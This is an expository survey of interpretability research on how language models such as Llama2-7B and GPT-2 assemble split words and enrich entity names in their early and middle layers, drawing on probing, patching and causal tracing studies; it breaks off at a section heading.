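Each attention layer has several heads, which compute their own weights and add their own outputs. In layer 1 of Llama2-7B, three heads account for most of the effect. Copying the output of head 27 closed 17% of the gap, and copying heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Copying all three closed 39%, well above the 24% sum of the separate results, so the heads reinforce one another's effects.

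Busigin and Pinter also tested separately where these heads attend and what they collect there. A head computes its attention weights from vectors called queries and keys, then uses those weights to sum a third set of vectors, the values. Copying only the values at the first piece reproduced almost the entire effect, while copying queries, keys or weights did very little. This means the heads attend to the first piece in much the same way in "poor" and "error", but the values there differ.

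The output of these heads points only slightly towards the starting vector of the whole word, so it is far from a finished word. Its average cosine similarity to that vector is 0.053, against −0.01 for the other heads. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016 in size, so 0.053 is small but probably not noise. Splits with a stronger push towards the whole word's vector also tended to succeed more often, with a rank correlation of 0.52.

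Attention also does not send a general signal that the word is complete. "Folder" and "food" receive nearly the same output from layer 1 attention, yet one split succeeds and the other fails. Head 27 mostly passes on which piece came first. Its outputs had a similarity of 0.998 between words with the same first piece, compared with 0.144 between words with different first pieces.

These results suggest that "advance + d" may fail because the attention heads pass on too weak a signal from "advance", or because the feed-forward layers fail to combine that signal with "d". Comparing the two splits of "advanced" cannot show which is the cause, because they have no pieces in common.

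### Looking up a word or composing it

Kaplan and colleagues describe the second step as retrieval. They draw on a common view of the feed-forward part as a memory, which in its simplest form is

m(x) = Σ g(k_n · x) v_n

Each neuron n has a key k_n and a value v_n. If the input x resembles the key, the function g returns a large number, and the neuron adds much of its value to the output. On a strict version of this view, "un", "h" and "appiness" together match a stored entry, and the output is the vector for "unhappiness".

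Busigin and Pinter conclude that the feed-forward part composes the word continuously rather than looking it up. They multiplied the layer 1 feed-forward output at the last piece by a factor between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at 0 to 0.95 at 1, the normal setting, and fell at higher factors. They argue that a lookup would produce a threshold or a step.

The smooth curve is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scaling happens after any lookup. If the feed-forward part did fetch a stored vector for the word, half of that vector would still point in the same direction, and later layers would probably respond to it in a graded way. A better test would change the input by blending the attention signals of "po" and "err" in small steps, then check whether the feed-forward output moves gradually from "poor" to "error" or jumps.

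Splits such as "ca + ts" rarely or never appeared in training, so the models in these experiments are unlikely to have a dictionary entry for each one. They still assemble most of them, which is a better reason to doubt a strict dictionary. However, the low decoding rate that Kaplan and colleagues found for Arabic suggests that assembly depends partly on words the model has stored.

The retrieval and composition accounts also overlap. Kaplan et al. call their lexicon "soft", meaning that it combines several vectors to form a word and may store the same word in more than one layer. The shared neurons in Pythia also suggest an overlap. A graded match against many overlapping neurons would explain both the successes with unfamiliar splits and the failures with rare words, and one could reasonably call it either retrieval or composition.

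### Why patching finds the word before decoding

Patching and the logit lens measure different things. In Llama2-7B, patching finds most of the information that identifies a split word after layer 2, several layers before the logit lens can decode the word.

In a patching experiment, the layers after the patch still run. If the state at "or" after layer 2 is copied from the "poor" run, another 28 layers process it before the measurement at layer 30. The state only has to contain what those layers need, which might be a finished representation of "poor" or just "or" with a record that "po" came before it. The result therefore shows when information from the first piece arrives, but the model may take several more layers to join the pieces.

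The lens does no further processing, so it detects "poor" only once the state resembles that word's starting vector. Patchscopes falls somewhere between the two because it processes the vector with a full run of the model, but inserts it at the bottom of the stack, where the model normally receives starting vectors.

The removal experiments differ in a similar way. Busigin and Pinter zeroed the feed-forward output of one layer at a time. Removing layer 1 had the largest effect and layer 0 nearly as much, while removing any one layer beyond layer 3 left canonicity above 0.93. Kaplan and colleagues removed outputs that begin to carry the word only around layers 3 and 4, yet this nearly abolished retrieval. The results could be reconciled if these later updates mostly turn the vector towards the word's starting vector, a change the lens needs but the model's own later layers may not. That would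 not easily explain the loss of capital cities, unless the removed outputs also contained facts about the countries. No experiment has yet applied both measures to the same words and the same removals.

The lens is probably the closer comparison for a linear probe, since both read the vector as it is. A property of the word may already be determined at layer 2 without being linearly readable there.

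### Longer words

Words with more pieces take more layers to assemble. Busigin and Pinter split single-token words into as many as six pieces and compared pairs that differ only in the first piece, such as "ant + ic + ipa + tion" and "part + ic + ipa + tion". With two pieces, the state at the last position closed 80% of the gap by layer 2. With three it took until layer 5, and with six until layer 6. The third piece therefore added about three layers, and each further piece added less than one on average.

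Distance within the word matters as well as length. When three-piece words differed only in the middle piece, the 80% mark came at layer 3 instead of layer 5.

Part of the information travels through the middle pieces. Busigin and Pinter took a successful run and replaced the hidden states at its middle pieces with those from the failed run. The middle pieces are the same in both words, so their states can differ only in what they have picked up from the first piece. Corrupting all the middle positions at layer 2 lowered canonicity by 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words.

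Each middle position mattered during a window of two or three layers, and the window moved about one layer deeper with each step along the word. Information from "ant" can thus reach "ic", then "ipa", then "tion", about one layer apart. In five-piece words, the joint drop was 1.6 times the sum of the separate drops, so when one position is corrupted, the others partly compensate. The 21% figure is probably an underestimate of how much the middle positions matter, because the corruption affected one layer at a time and information could still pass at the others.

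A probe at a middle piece may therefore find traces of a partly assembled word, such as the "Lay" in "Layla".

### Positional encoding and the number of layers

Busigin and Pinter repeated the tests on twelve models from eight families and found both steps in all of them. In each model, the layers where the feed-forward output mattered overlapped with or came just after the layers where the last piece was still attending to the first. The number of layers varied widely with how each model encodes word order.

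Attention needs position information to tell the previous token from one a hundred tokens back. Older models such as GPT-2 learn a vector for each absolute position and add it to the token's starting vector. Rotary encoding (RoPE), which Llama uses, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the attention score reflects the distance between tokens. ALiBi lowers the attention score in proportion to distance. The table gives the first layer, counting from zero, at which the state at the last piece closes 80% of the gap.

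| Model | Encoding | Layers in model | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | Rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama2-7B | Rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia-410M | Rotary | 24 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia-1B | Rotary | 16 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Rotary | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
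| OPT-1.3B | Learned | 24 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| GPT2-Large | Learned | 36 | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT2-XL | Learned | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | Learned | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Size doesn't explain the pattern. The three Pythia models need the same number of layers, although the largest has about 17 times as many parameters as the smallest. GPT-J and GPT-Neo share a tokenizer and a training corpus but differ by four layers on two-piece words. The division is less clear when depth is measured as a share of the network's layers. GPT2-XL reaches 80% at layer 7 of 48, about 15% of the way through, while Pythia-1B reaches it at layer 3 of 16, about 19% of the way through.

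Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with access to relative distance can pick out the previous piece in a single step, whereas a model with learned positions must first compute which token is the previous one. This is plausible but untested, and the models differ in many other ways. Training two models that differ only in positional encoding would be a much stronger test.

GPT-2's weights show what such a model has to learn. Kamoda and colleagues analysed the first attention layer of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, without running any text through it. The input at each position is the sum of a token vector e and a position vector p, divided by a normalizing factor σ. For one head, the score that position i gives to position j, before the final conversion into weights, then splits into six terms:

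s(i, j) = (e_i W e_j + p_i W p_j + p_i W e_j + e_i W p_j) / (σ_i σ_j) + (b e_j + b p_j) / σ_j

The matrix W combines the head's query and key weights, and b comes from its bias. The first term, e_i W e_j, depends only on the two tokens, so it can be computed for every pair in the vocabulary. When the current token is "iens", "␣sap" (as in "sapiens") has the highest score of all 50,257 tokens in head 7, followed by "Al" (as in "Aliens"). In head 4, the highest-scoring token for "tarian" is "Liber". Names show the same pattern. For example, "␣Peter" and "␣Michael" score highly when the current token is "␣Jackson".

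Kamoda and colleagues tested whether each head's token scores rank pairs that are common in real text above other pairs. They used AUROC, which is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. Head 7 scored 0.88, while head 1 scored only 0.40 because it mainly matches a token with itself.

Two of the other terms, p_i W p_j and b p_j, depend only on position. One has a wavy shape and the other rises steadily through the text, and together they favour nearby tokens. GPT-2 has thus learned a preference that ALiBi builds in. On real text, head 7 attended mostly to the nearest tokens, as expected from the weights.

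These findings show that the first layer is suited to finding the rest of a word, but not that the word is assembled there. In GPT2-Large and GPT2-XL, the state after layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap. Kamoda and colleagues studied a smaller model, so the results don't conflict directly, but they suggest that early attention to the right piece is only a first step. Kamoda and colleagues also did not find what stops the mechanism from joining a single-token word, which is already complete, to its close neighbours.

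### Predicting whether assembly will succeed

The early layers settle enough of the outcome for a probe to predict it. The direction that Busigin and Pinter fitted for this is the difference between the average hidden states of the best and worst fifths of splits:

d = (μ_successful − μ_failed) / ‖μ_successful − μ_failed‖

A new split is scored by how far its hidden state extends along d. After layer 2 of Llama2-7B, the AUROC was 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. Shuffling the labels reduced the AUROC to chance. Across all twelve models, each probed at the layer where its two-piece words reach 80%, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 in context.

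A direction fitted on isolated words also worked on different words in sentences, with an AUROC of 0.91 at layer 2. It became less accurate in deeper layers, where the word's final token has taken in more of the surrounding text. To use such a direction on ordinary prose, one should therefore read it in an early layer or fit it on words in context.

These scores overstate how well the probe would do in practice, because Busigin and Pinter left out the middle 60% of splits, where success and failure are hardest to tell apart. They also measured success by similarity to the model's own single-token representation, so a split word that the model could represent in some other usable form would count as a failure.

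The main limitation is that the researchers could test only words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, whereas the words a model has to assemble in everyday use are mostly rare words, technical terms and names. For these, the best evidence on mechanism is the attention comparison by Kaplan and colleagues, which used natural splits and also pointed to layers 1 and 2. This suggests that attention combines the pieces of ordinary split words just as early. No one has yet tested whether the feed-forward part then treats them in the same way.

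## The loss of token identity at the last subword

As a model assembles a word at its last subword, the word's individual tokens become harder to recover from the hidden state there. Feucht and colleagues found that their linear probes became much worse at recovering either token of names like "Star Wars" by about layer 10. They had expected the opposite, because a hidden state at "Wars" that represents the whole name might well contain a record of "Star".

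Token erasure is the drop, over the early layers, in how well a linear probe at the last subword recovers that token and the ones before it. The term describes only what a linear probe can read. The information might be gone, the vector might still hold it in a form the probe misses, or the model might retrieve it from other positions when needed.

### Probing for neighbouring tokens

Feucht and colleagues trained their probes for Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b on text from the Pile, a large open text collection. A probe at offset 0 predicts the token at its own position, a probe at −1 predicts the previous token, and a probe at +1 predicts the next token.

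They then tested the probes on CounterFact, a dataset of prompts about named subjects, such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". They kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, which left 5,063 for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b. At the subject's last token, the probes' accuracy in identifying that token and the ones before it dropped sharply over the early layers. The other tokens in the same prompts showed no such drop.

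Some loss of token identity is normal. On unseen Pile text, accuracy for the next token rose with depth, while accuracy for the current and previous tokens declined gradually. Token erasure is the much steeper and earlier decline at the ends of names.

The effect could have come from CounterFact's short, templated prompts, so Feucht and colleagues repeated the test on 500 Wikipedia articles, using names that the spaCy library marked and words that the tokenizer splits. They found the same drop for both names and words in both models.

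### First, middle and single tokens

The paper's main text and a figure caption say that only the last token of a name shows erasure, but the appendix says that the drop "still exists" at first and middle tokens, though it is less drastic. The safer reading is that erasure is strongest at the last token but also occurs at the others.

Middle tokens are the best control. In "Empire State Building", both "State" and "Building" follow another token of the name, but only "Building" completes it. If accuracy falls much further at "Building", being inside a name can't by itself explain the extra drop.

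For single-token subjects, the probes recovered the previous token nearly 100% of the time, which looks even more striking but is a less fair comparison. The token before a one-token name lies outside the name and is often a common word such as "of" or "in", which is easier to recover than a piece of a rare surname.

Feucht and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that a shortage of names in the probes' training data explains the erasure. First, poor training on names should also have lowered the probes' accuracy on first and middle tokens. Second, token sequences from subjects appeared in the training text about as often as other test sequences did, with a median of zero occurrences for both. Removing the few non-subject sequences that appeared often did not eliminate the erasure.

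These checks make it unlikely that rare names alone explain the drop. They don't test whether last tokens need a separate probe, because the same probe was used for every kind of position.

One plausible reason for the difference is that exact tokens are more useful for prediction in the middle of a name than at its end. The token after "Empire State" depends on the exact tokens before it, while the word after "Building" depends more on what the name refers to. The tests didn't examine this explanation directly. They also covered only names the model could answer questions about, so erasure may be weaker for obscure or invented names.

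### The erasure score

Feucht and colleagues turned the pattern into a score for any sequence of tokens, in order to find the sequences that a model treats as units. They first measure how far the probe's probability for the correct token falls between layer 1 and layer 9, counting from zero:

δ(t, i) = P₁(token t+i) − P₉(token t+i)

Here t is the position of the hidden state and i is the offset. A positive δ means that the token has become harder to read. For a sequence of n tokens at positions p to q, the score is

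ψ(p, q) = [δ(q, 0) + Σ s(t, i) δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

The sum covers every position t from p to q and the offsets i = −1 and −2. The sign s is +1 if token t+i is inside the sequence and −1 if it comes before the start. So a sequence scores highly if its own tokens become less readable while the tokens before it stay readable.

Suppose a tokenizer splits "Glimbort", the name of an invented town, into "Glim" and "bort" in the phrase "near old Glimbort". The probabilities below are also invented.

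| Hidden state at | Token to recover | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | δ | Sign | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bort | bort | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.80 | + | 0.80 |
| bort | Glim | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | + | 0.70 |
| bort | old | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | − | −0.10 |
| Glim | old | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | − | −0.05 |
| Glim | near | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 | − | 0.10 |

The contributions sum to 1.45, and dividing by five gives a score of 0.29. The last row raises the score because "near" has become easier to read at "Glim", even though this is not erasure.

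### How high a two-token sequence can score

Only two of the five terms for a two-token sequence concern tokens inside it. If the probability in each drops from 1 to 0, they contribute 2 in total, so the score can't exceed 2/5, or 0.4, unless tokens before the sequence become more readable. For a sequence of n tokens, the limit is (2n − 2)/(2n + 1), which is 0.57 for three tokens and 0.67 for four.

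Many of the published scores are higher than this. In the list for Llama-2-7b on Pile text, "storm" has a length of two and a score of 0.716. If that length is right and the word came from the middle of a document, the tokens before it must have gained at least 5 × 0.716 − 2 = 1.58 in total probability across the three outside terms.

But the length may be wrong. The same list gives "lower case" a length of three, which suggests that the lengths include the special start token that Llama places before a text. The code that Feucht (2024) released also treats the start of a document differently, dividing by the number of terms that exist instead of always by 1 + 2n. Just after the start token, a two-token sequence has four terms and a limit of 0.5. If the sequence includes the start token, it has two terms and a limit of 1, so it could reach 0.716 through erasure alone.

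The word "dramatic" is a clearer case. It appears well into the passage about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk that Feucht and colleagues use as a demonstration. It consists of "dram" and "atic" and scores 0.582. The preceding tokens, the "rupt" of "abrupt" and the comma before "dramatic", must therefore have gained at least 0.91 in total.

So a two-token sequence can exceed 0.4, but in the middle of a document it does so only if the outside terms contribute. It could reach 0.6 without any erasure if all three outside terms rose from 0 to 1. This is probably uncommon, since the probe tests found drops at last tokens. Feucht and colleagues designed the score knowing that tokens outside a unit often stay readable or become more so. But a high score is evidence of a boundary and doesn't show how much of the word's own token information has been erased. Reporting the δ values inside the word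 separately is a better way to measure erasure.

Another complication is that δ is based on probabilities. If the probability of the right token falls from 0.9 to 0.5, δ is 0.4, but that token may still rank first. The accuracy curves don't have this problem.

### Sequences recovered from text

To extract a vocabulary, Feucht and colleagues scored every sequence in a document, chose the highest-scoring one, and kept adding the next highest that did not overlap with those already chosen. They then averaged the scores of each multi-token sequence that appeared more than once. This gave about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b and 900 for Llama-3-8b from 500 Wikipedia articles.

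For Llama-2-7b, 44.9% of the sequences were multi-token words or named entities, compared with about 5% for Llama-3-8b. On Pile text, the figures were about 30% and 3%. The 44.9% is the sum of 30.6% for words and 14.3% for entities. A name such as "Kuwait" is both a multi-token word and a named entity, so the true share is lower if the sum counted such names twice.

The method also had low recall. It recovered only 1.6% of the multi-token words in the articles for Llama-2-7b and about 0.1% for Llama-3-8b, partly because it discards any sequence found only once. Recall also depended on the layer where the score ended. For Llama-2-7b, it was only 0.2–0.3% when the score ended at layer 5, 13, 17 or 21 instead of layer 9.

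Feucht and colleagues explain the low share for Llama-3-8b by its vocabulary, which is four times as large. Since more words are single tokens, the remaining multi-token units may be phrases such as "gold medalists". This fits some of the results, but the list also includes "order of the NK" and "game goes in extra time, if the scored", which are not plausible units of meaning. The probes still show erasure in Llama-3-8b on average, but the score is a poor way to find which words the model treats as units.

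### Whether a failed probe means lost information

A linear probe can fail even when a vector still determines the right answer. Suppose the state at "astern" identifies the word "northeastern" but no longer has separate components for its four pieces. The tokenizer always splits that word in the same way, so anyone who knows the word and the tokenizer can work out the pieces. But the mapping from words to pieces is arbitrary, so a linear probe would have little chance of applying it to words it had never seen.

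The Patchscopes experiments by Kaplan and colleagues support this possibility, since Llama2-7B could reconstruct all the pieces of most words from a single last-subword vector. Reconstruction worked less well with vectors from deeper layers, so the experiments don't show that every word remains recoverable after layer 9.

The vector might also encode the same information differently at the last subword. Suppose a token's vector is e at ordinary positions and Re at last subwords, where R is a rotation. The rotation loses no information, because its inverse restores e. But a linear probe W that reads the token correctly from e may fail on Re, even though a different linear probe could still read it.

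The training text probably contained plenty of last subwords, so rarity is a weak explanation for such a failure. For Llama-2-7b, the paper counts about 80,600 last tokens of split words among some 256,000 tokens in the Wikipedia sample, nearly a third. This count should be treated with some caution, because the paper gives a larger one for Llama-3-8b, whose bigger vocabulary should split fewer words. Even with many examples, a single probe may have to compromise between two arrangements.

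The probes were also hard to train. Each Llama-2-7b probe had 4,096 × 32,000 weights, about 131 million, but an average of only 13 training tokens per vocabulary entry. For Llama-3-8b the average was about three. With so few examples, a probe needs a simple and consistent code for each token, and may miss one that takes more examples to learn. The lack of data can't by itself explain why accuracy drops between layers, since the training text was the same for every layer.

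A better test would be to train new probes only on last subwords and evaluate them on words held out from training. If a linear probe recovered the subwords of these unseen words, the last subword's vector would still contain that information in a different linear encoding. If only a nonlinear probe succeeded, the encoding would be nonlinear. If a probe succeeded only on words from the training set, that would suggest it had learned which subwords belong to which word.

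Similarly, a model can produce letters that a probe cannot find in the token's vector. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that language models can spell out single tokens, but that a linear classifier could not extract the letters from the tokens' starting vectors. The experiment therefore used a small nonlinear network to predict the letter at each position in a token. Even so, the paper titles that part "Embeddings do not Know Characters". If that is right, the model must supply at least some of the spelling from the weights of its later layers.

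Each layer adds to the hidden state, so a token's original component remains unless a later layer cancels it by adding its opposite. Later layers might instead add so much else that the probe can no longer detect the component, even though it is still there. The probe results look the same in both cases. Patching could help distinguish them by restoring the suspected token component in a middle layer and checking whether the model becomes better at copying or spelling the word.

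### Two routes for copying a word

Even if information about a piece were erased from the last subword, later positions could often read it from another subword. In "northeastern", the states at "␣n", "ort" and "he" remain available to every later position, and probing showed much less erasure there. Only the final piece, "astern", has no earlier copy within the word, but later positions can still read it in the early layers, before it is erased.

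Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) show in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that models use these separate positions. They distinguish two kinds of induction heads, the attention heads that copy material from earlier in a text. Token heads copy one token at a time, and concept heads copy a whole word or name.

To find concept heads, they wrote a string of random tokens followed by a multi-token name, then repeated the random string. In a second prompt, they replaced the first half so there was no name to copy. They patched the output of one head at a time from the original prompt into the second and measured the probability of the name's second token. They patched one step before the model would normally start on the name's first token, so a head that raised the probability of the second token had probably passed on more than the next token. To find token heads, they replaced the name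 with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token.

The two sets of heads overlapped little. In Llama-2-7b, heads that copied names tended to attend to the name's last token (r = 0.44), while heads that copied random tokens tended to attend to the next token to copy (r = 0.63). For example, the tokenizer splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When the word is about to be copied, a token head attends to "window" and a concept head attends to "ane".

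Feucht and colleagues then disabled the heads by replacing their outputs with averages. Without the top concept heads, Llama-2-7b became worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy word lists exactly. Without the token heads, it failed to copy nonsense but could still translate. With 32 token heads disabled, it tended to paraphrase a passage it would otherwise have repeated word for word. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but disabling token heads in Pythia-6.9b gave less clear results.

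These results fit the idea that the model gets the word as a whole mainly from the last subword, and gets the exact wording separately from the positions of the individual subwords. The concept heads also offer some evidence that token identity is not completely lost at the last subword, since they usually attend to the name's last token but make its second token more likely.

It is still unclear how the model copies the final piece of a word. To copy "ane" exactly, a token head would normally attend to the position of "ane", where a linear probe has trouble reading that token in the middle layers. Many token heads are in late layers, and either they can read what the probe misses or the model relies on concept heads to finish the word. The word-list tests can't be used to distinguish between these explanations because they scored only the first token of each answer. A more informative test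 would disable the concept heads and score the final piece of each copied word.

### Surface form in a smaller subspace

The same heads offer a way to separate meaning from spelling at the last subword. A head's value weights V and output weights O determine what it copies from a position. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added the products of these weights for the top 80 heads of one type:

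L = Σ O(h) V(h)

They multiplied the hidden state at a word's last token by L, which is called a "concept lens" when built from the concept heads and a "token lens" when built from the token heads. They tested both lenses on word arithmetic in Llama-2-7b. For example, the vector for "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" should be closest to "Beijing". The concept lens solved 80% of these capital-city problems, compared with 47% for the raw hidden states.

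The token lens worked better for changes to a word's form, such as "code" to "coding" or "search" to "searches". It was less accurate on some of these tasks than one might expect, and its wrong answers were often words from the sum. Still, it found information about written form at the position where the earlier probes had trouble recovering tokens. Keeping only the 256 strongest of 4,096 dimensions did not reduce either lens's accuracy.

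This seems to conflict with the erasure results. The token lens L is linear, so any linear probe W that works on the lens output Lx is equivalent to a linear probe WL on the raw state x. If the lens reveals which tokens made up a word, a suitable linear probe could have found them in the raw state. The results may differ because many test words were single tokens, which may undergo no erasure. The lens may also reveal an ending such as "-ing" without revealing which tokens made up the word, or the original probes may have generalized poorly to last subwords. Using the token lens to try to recover each token of multi-token words would help distinguish these explanations.

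The evidence suggests that the model is more likely to change how it stores a word's pieces than to lose them completely. It can often reconstruct them from the whole word, and most are still readable at their own positions. Nobody has shown that the final piece survives in full at the last subword after the early layers, and it may not.

### Probing for spelling and for meaning

The last subword's state in a middle layer is a poor place to probe for spelling. To recover a word's letters or tokens, it is better to read each piece at its own position, preferably in an early layer, or to combine the states from all the pieces. A property of the whole spelling, such as word length, is harder to probe. A single vector can't reflect it until attention has brought in the earlier pieces, and information about those pieces fades soon afterwards. In the Llama models, that leaves a window of roughly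 layers 2 to 8, but other models may differ.

A probe that succeeds in a later layer might give the first letter of "northeastern" because it has learned to recognize that word, without reading the letter from the vector. Testing the probe on words absent from its training data helps detect this. A probe's failure is weak evidence that the model can't spell the word, because the model can also use information from earlier positions and its later layers.

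Erasure is mostly helpful when probing for meaning. Many town names end in a piece like "ville", and in the first layers a probe for places could succeed by detecting that piece alone. By the middle layers this shortcut is less available to a linear probe, so success there is better evidence that the probe detects something about the whole name. Erasure also roughly coincides with the model adding facts about an entity to its last token. This timing doesn't show that one causes the other, and strong erasure at a given name doesn't prove that the model has added the right facts.

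The shortcut may not disappear completely, so the probe must still be compared with one on the starting vectors. The words before the name are another risk, because they tend to remain readable at the name's tokens. If most places in the data follow "in" and most people follow "by", a probe may learn to detect the preposition instead of the kind of entity. Placing both kinds of name after the same words removes that clue. Results for single-token and multi-token names should also be reported separately, since only multi-token names have shown this kind of erasure.

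## How facts about an entity collect at its last token

A name is often made of meaningful words, but combining their meanings doesn't give the information a probe usually looks for. Unlike the meaning of "unhappiness", which follows from "un-", "happy" and "-ness", the fact that the Space Needle is a tower in Seattle can't be worked out from "space" and "needle", so a model must have learned it in training. If a probe finds the city at the name's last token, the model has therefore gone beyond detokenization and added an attribute of the thing named, which is called enrichment.

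The model can't simply attach such facts to the separate pieces of a name, because different names share those pieces. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts from Google DeepMind, gives the example of "Adam Smith", which has little to do with "Adam Driver" or "Will Smith".

### Causal tracing

The last token of a name became the standard place to look after Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) published *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They introduced causal tracing, the form of activation patching that adds noise to a name's tokens and then restores one hidden state from the ordinary run. The effect of a state is

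effect = P(answer | noise, state restored) − P(answer | noise)

The experiment used 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, completes correctly. The noise reduced the correct answer's average probability from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the hidden state at the name's last token after layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of what the noise had removed. An appendix gives the restored probability as 15.0%, a gain of only 6.5 points, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Restoring states just before the answer also had a large effect, as expected, but the peak at the name was a new finding.

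Meng and colleagues then restored either the feed-forward or the attention outputs across ten consecutive layers at a time. At the name's last token, feed-forward outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 points and attention outputs by 1.6. Restoring a single layer's output usually had almost no effect, which suggests that the model builds up the information over many layers.

The most informative test combined the two methods. The researchers restored a hidden state at the last token but kept the feed-forward outputs of later layers at that token at their noisy values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of it. So a low-layer state helps only if the feed-forward layers can still process it, and a higher one already contains what they add. We would expect this if the model first identifies the name and then adds facts about it.

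The pattern also appeared in smaller GPT-2 models, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that in GPT-J, the earliest attention layers also have a strong effect at the last token, and suggests that these layers recognize the name as a unit.

Causal tracing is weaker evidence about where the model stores a fact. Meng and colleagues changed GPT-2 XL's answers by editing one middle feed-forward layer, using the state at the name's last token to select what to change. However, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that edits can also succeed outside the locations that tracing identifies. This matters less for probing, which depends on what the vector contains and not on which weights supplied it.

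### Measuring enrichment

Tracing shows that the state at the last token helps produce one answer. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines how much else that state contains. The study uses about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, again keeping only those the model answered correctly.

They applied the usual logit lens to the hidden state and took the 50 vocabulary entries that matched best. They then compared these with a set of words related to the subject, which they collected from Wikipedia paragraphs that mention it, leaving out common words and short fragments. The attributes rate is the share of the 50 that belong to this set:

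attributes rate = |T ∩ A| / 50

T contains the 50 best matches, and A contains the related tokens. For GPT-2 XL, A had about 1,150 tokens on average, so 50 tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary would score around 2%.

At the name's last token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In the middle and upper layers, it was much higher there than at the name's first token, at the token just after the name, or at the end of the prompt. The comparison with the token just after the name is especially useful because the model has also processed the entire name by that position.

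Little of this information was present at the start, when the average of a name's starting vectors scored 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. The best single piece scored higher, at 19.3% and 28.6%, so some names contain a piece that carries information about the entity.

To find the source of the rest, Geva and colleagues set the outputs of ten consecutive layers at the last token to zero. Removing early feed-forward outputs reduced the rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88%, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. This agrees with Meng and colleagues' finding that feed-forward layers contribute most, but it attributes more of that contribution to the early layers.

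For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, for example, the lens's best matches at layer 13 of GPT-J include "ice" and "career", along with many irrelevant ones. By layer 17, they include "hockey", "NHL" and "Canadian".

The attributes rate measures relatedness, which is a looser standard than truth. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2 XL's matches include "Indonesia" and "government" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A wrong country could still count if the Wikipedia paragraphs mentioned it. The rate shows that the vector moves towards the right subject area, but other methods are needed to test whether the vector contains a particular fact.

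### Looking up an athlete's sport

Nanda and colleagues studied one attribute, the sport an athlete plays, in more detail. They gave Pythia 2.8B, a 32-layer model, prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

For names of two tokens, they could reduce the process to a short sequence:

1. Attention layers 0 and 1 bring the first name to the position of the surname, where the model holds roughly the sum of the two tokens' vectors.
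2. Feed-forward layers 2 to 6 turn this sum into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport.
3. Attention heads in middle and late layers copy the sport to the end of the prompt.

The first two steps still worked when the researchers disabled all attention from layer 2 onwards, which removed the first name's other routes to the surname. They also built a classifier without any training, using the directions that a single attention head in layer 16 uses to tell the three sports apart. It was right for 86% of the athletes. Because later components of the model use these directions, this result is better evidence than a trained probe's accuracy that the model relies on the information.

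How the feed-forward layers find the sport remains unclear. Nanda and colleagues ruled out the simplest account, in which certain neurons respond to "Michael" followed by "Jordan" and retrieve every stored fact about him at once. Different facts about Jordan depended on largely different neurons, and probe accuracy improved gradually over several layers. Nanda later called the results "fairly negative" for explaining such lookups neuron by neuron, though he still ranked the analysis among the factual recall studies he trusts most.

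The three studies found different depths. An athlete's sport is readable a fifth of the way through Pythia, causal tracing peaks about a third of the way through GPT-2 XL, and the attributes rate keeps rising into GPT-2 XL's upper layers. The different methods probably explain part of this variation, since a trained classifier can often detect an attribute at an earlier layer than the logit lens can. The models and facts also differ, so no single layer marks the end of enrichment.

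### The Space Needle, layer by layer

In a trace from *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the tokenizer split "Space Needle" into "Space", "Need" and "le". The model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 with the name intact and 0.001 with noise added to the name's tokens, so the prediction depended almost entirely on the name.

Suppose GPT-J, which has 28 layers, receives these three pieces. No one experiment follows the name through every stage, but the results for other names and words suggest roughly this course:

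| Layers | Likely content of the hidden state at "le" |
|---|---|
| Before the first layer | The token "le", with the same vector as in any other word |
| 0–2 | Information from "Space" and "Need" arrives through attention |
| 3–7 | Feed-forward layers begin to add facts about the tower |
| 7–17 | A linear map can read some attributes, such as the city |
| 17–27 | Attributes remain, but the prediction of the next word takes up more of the vector |

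The token "Need" in "Space Needle" is misleading because the verb "need" has nothing to do with towers or needles. A probe at that position might pick up some information about needing things. A probe at "le" can pick up the landmark only after the model has combined the three tokens and retrieved its stored information about the landmark.

### Places and dates

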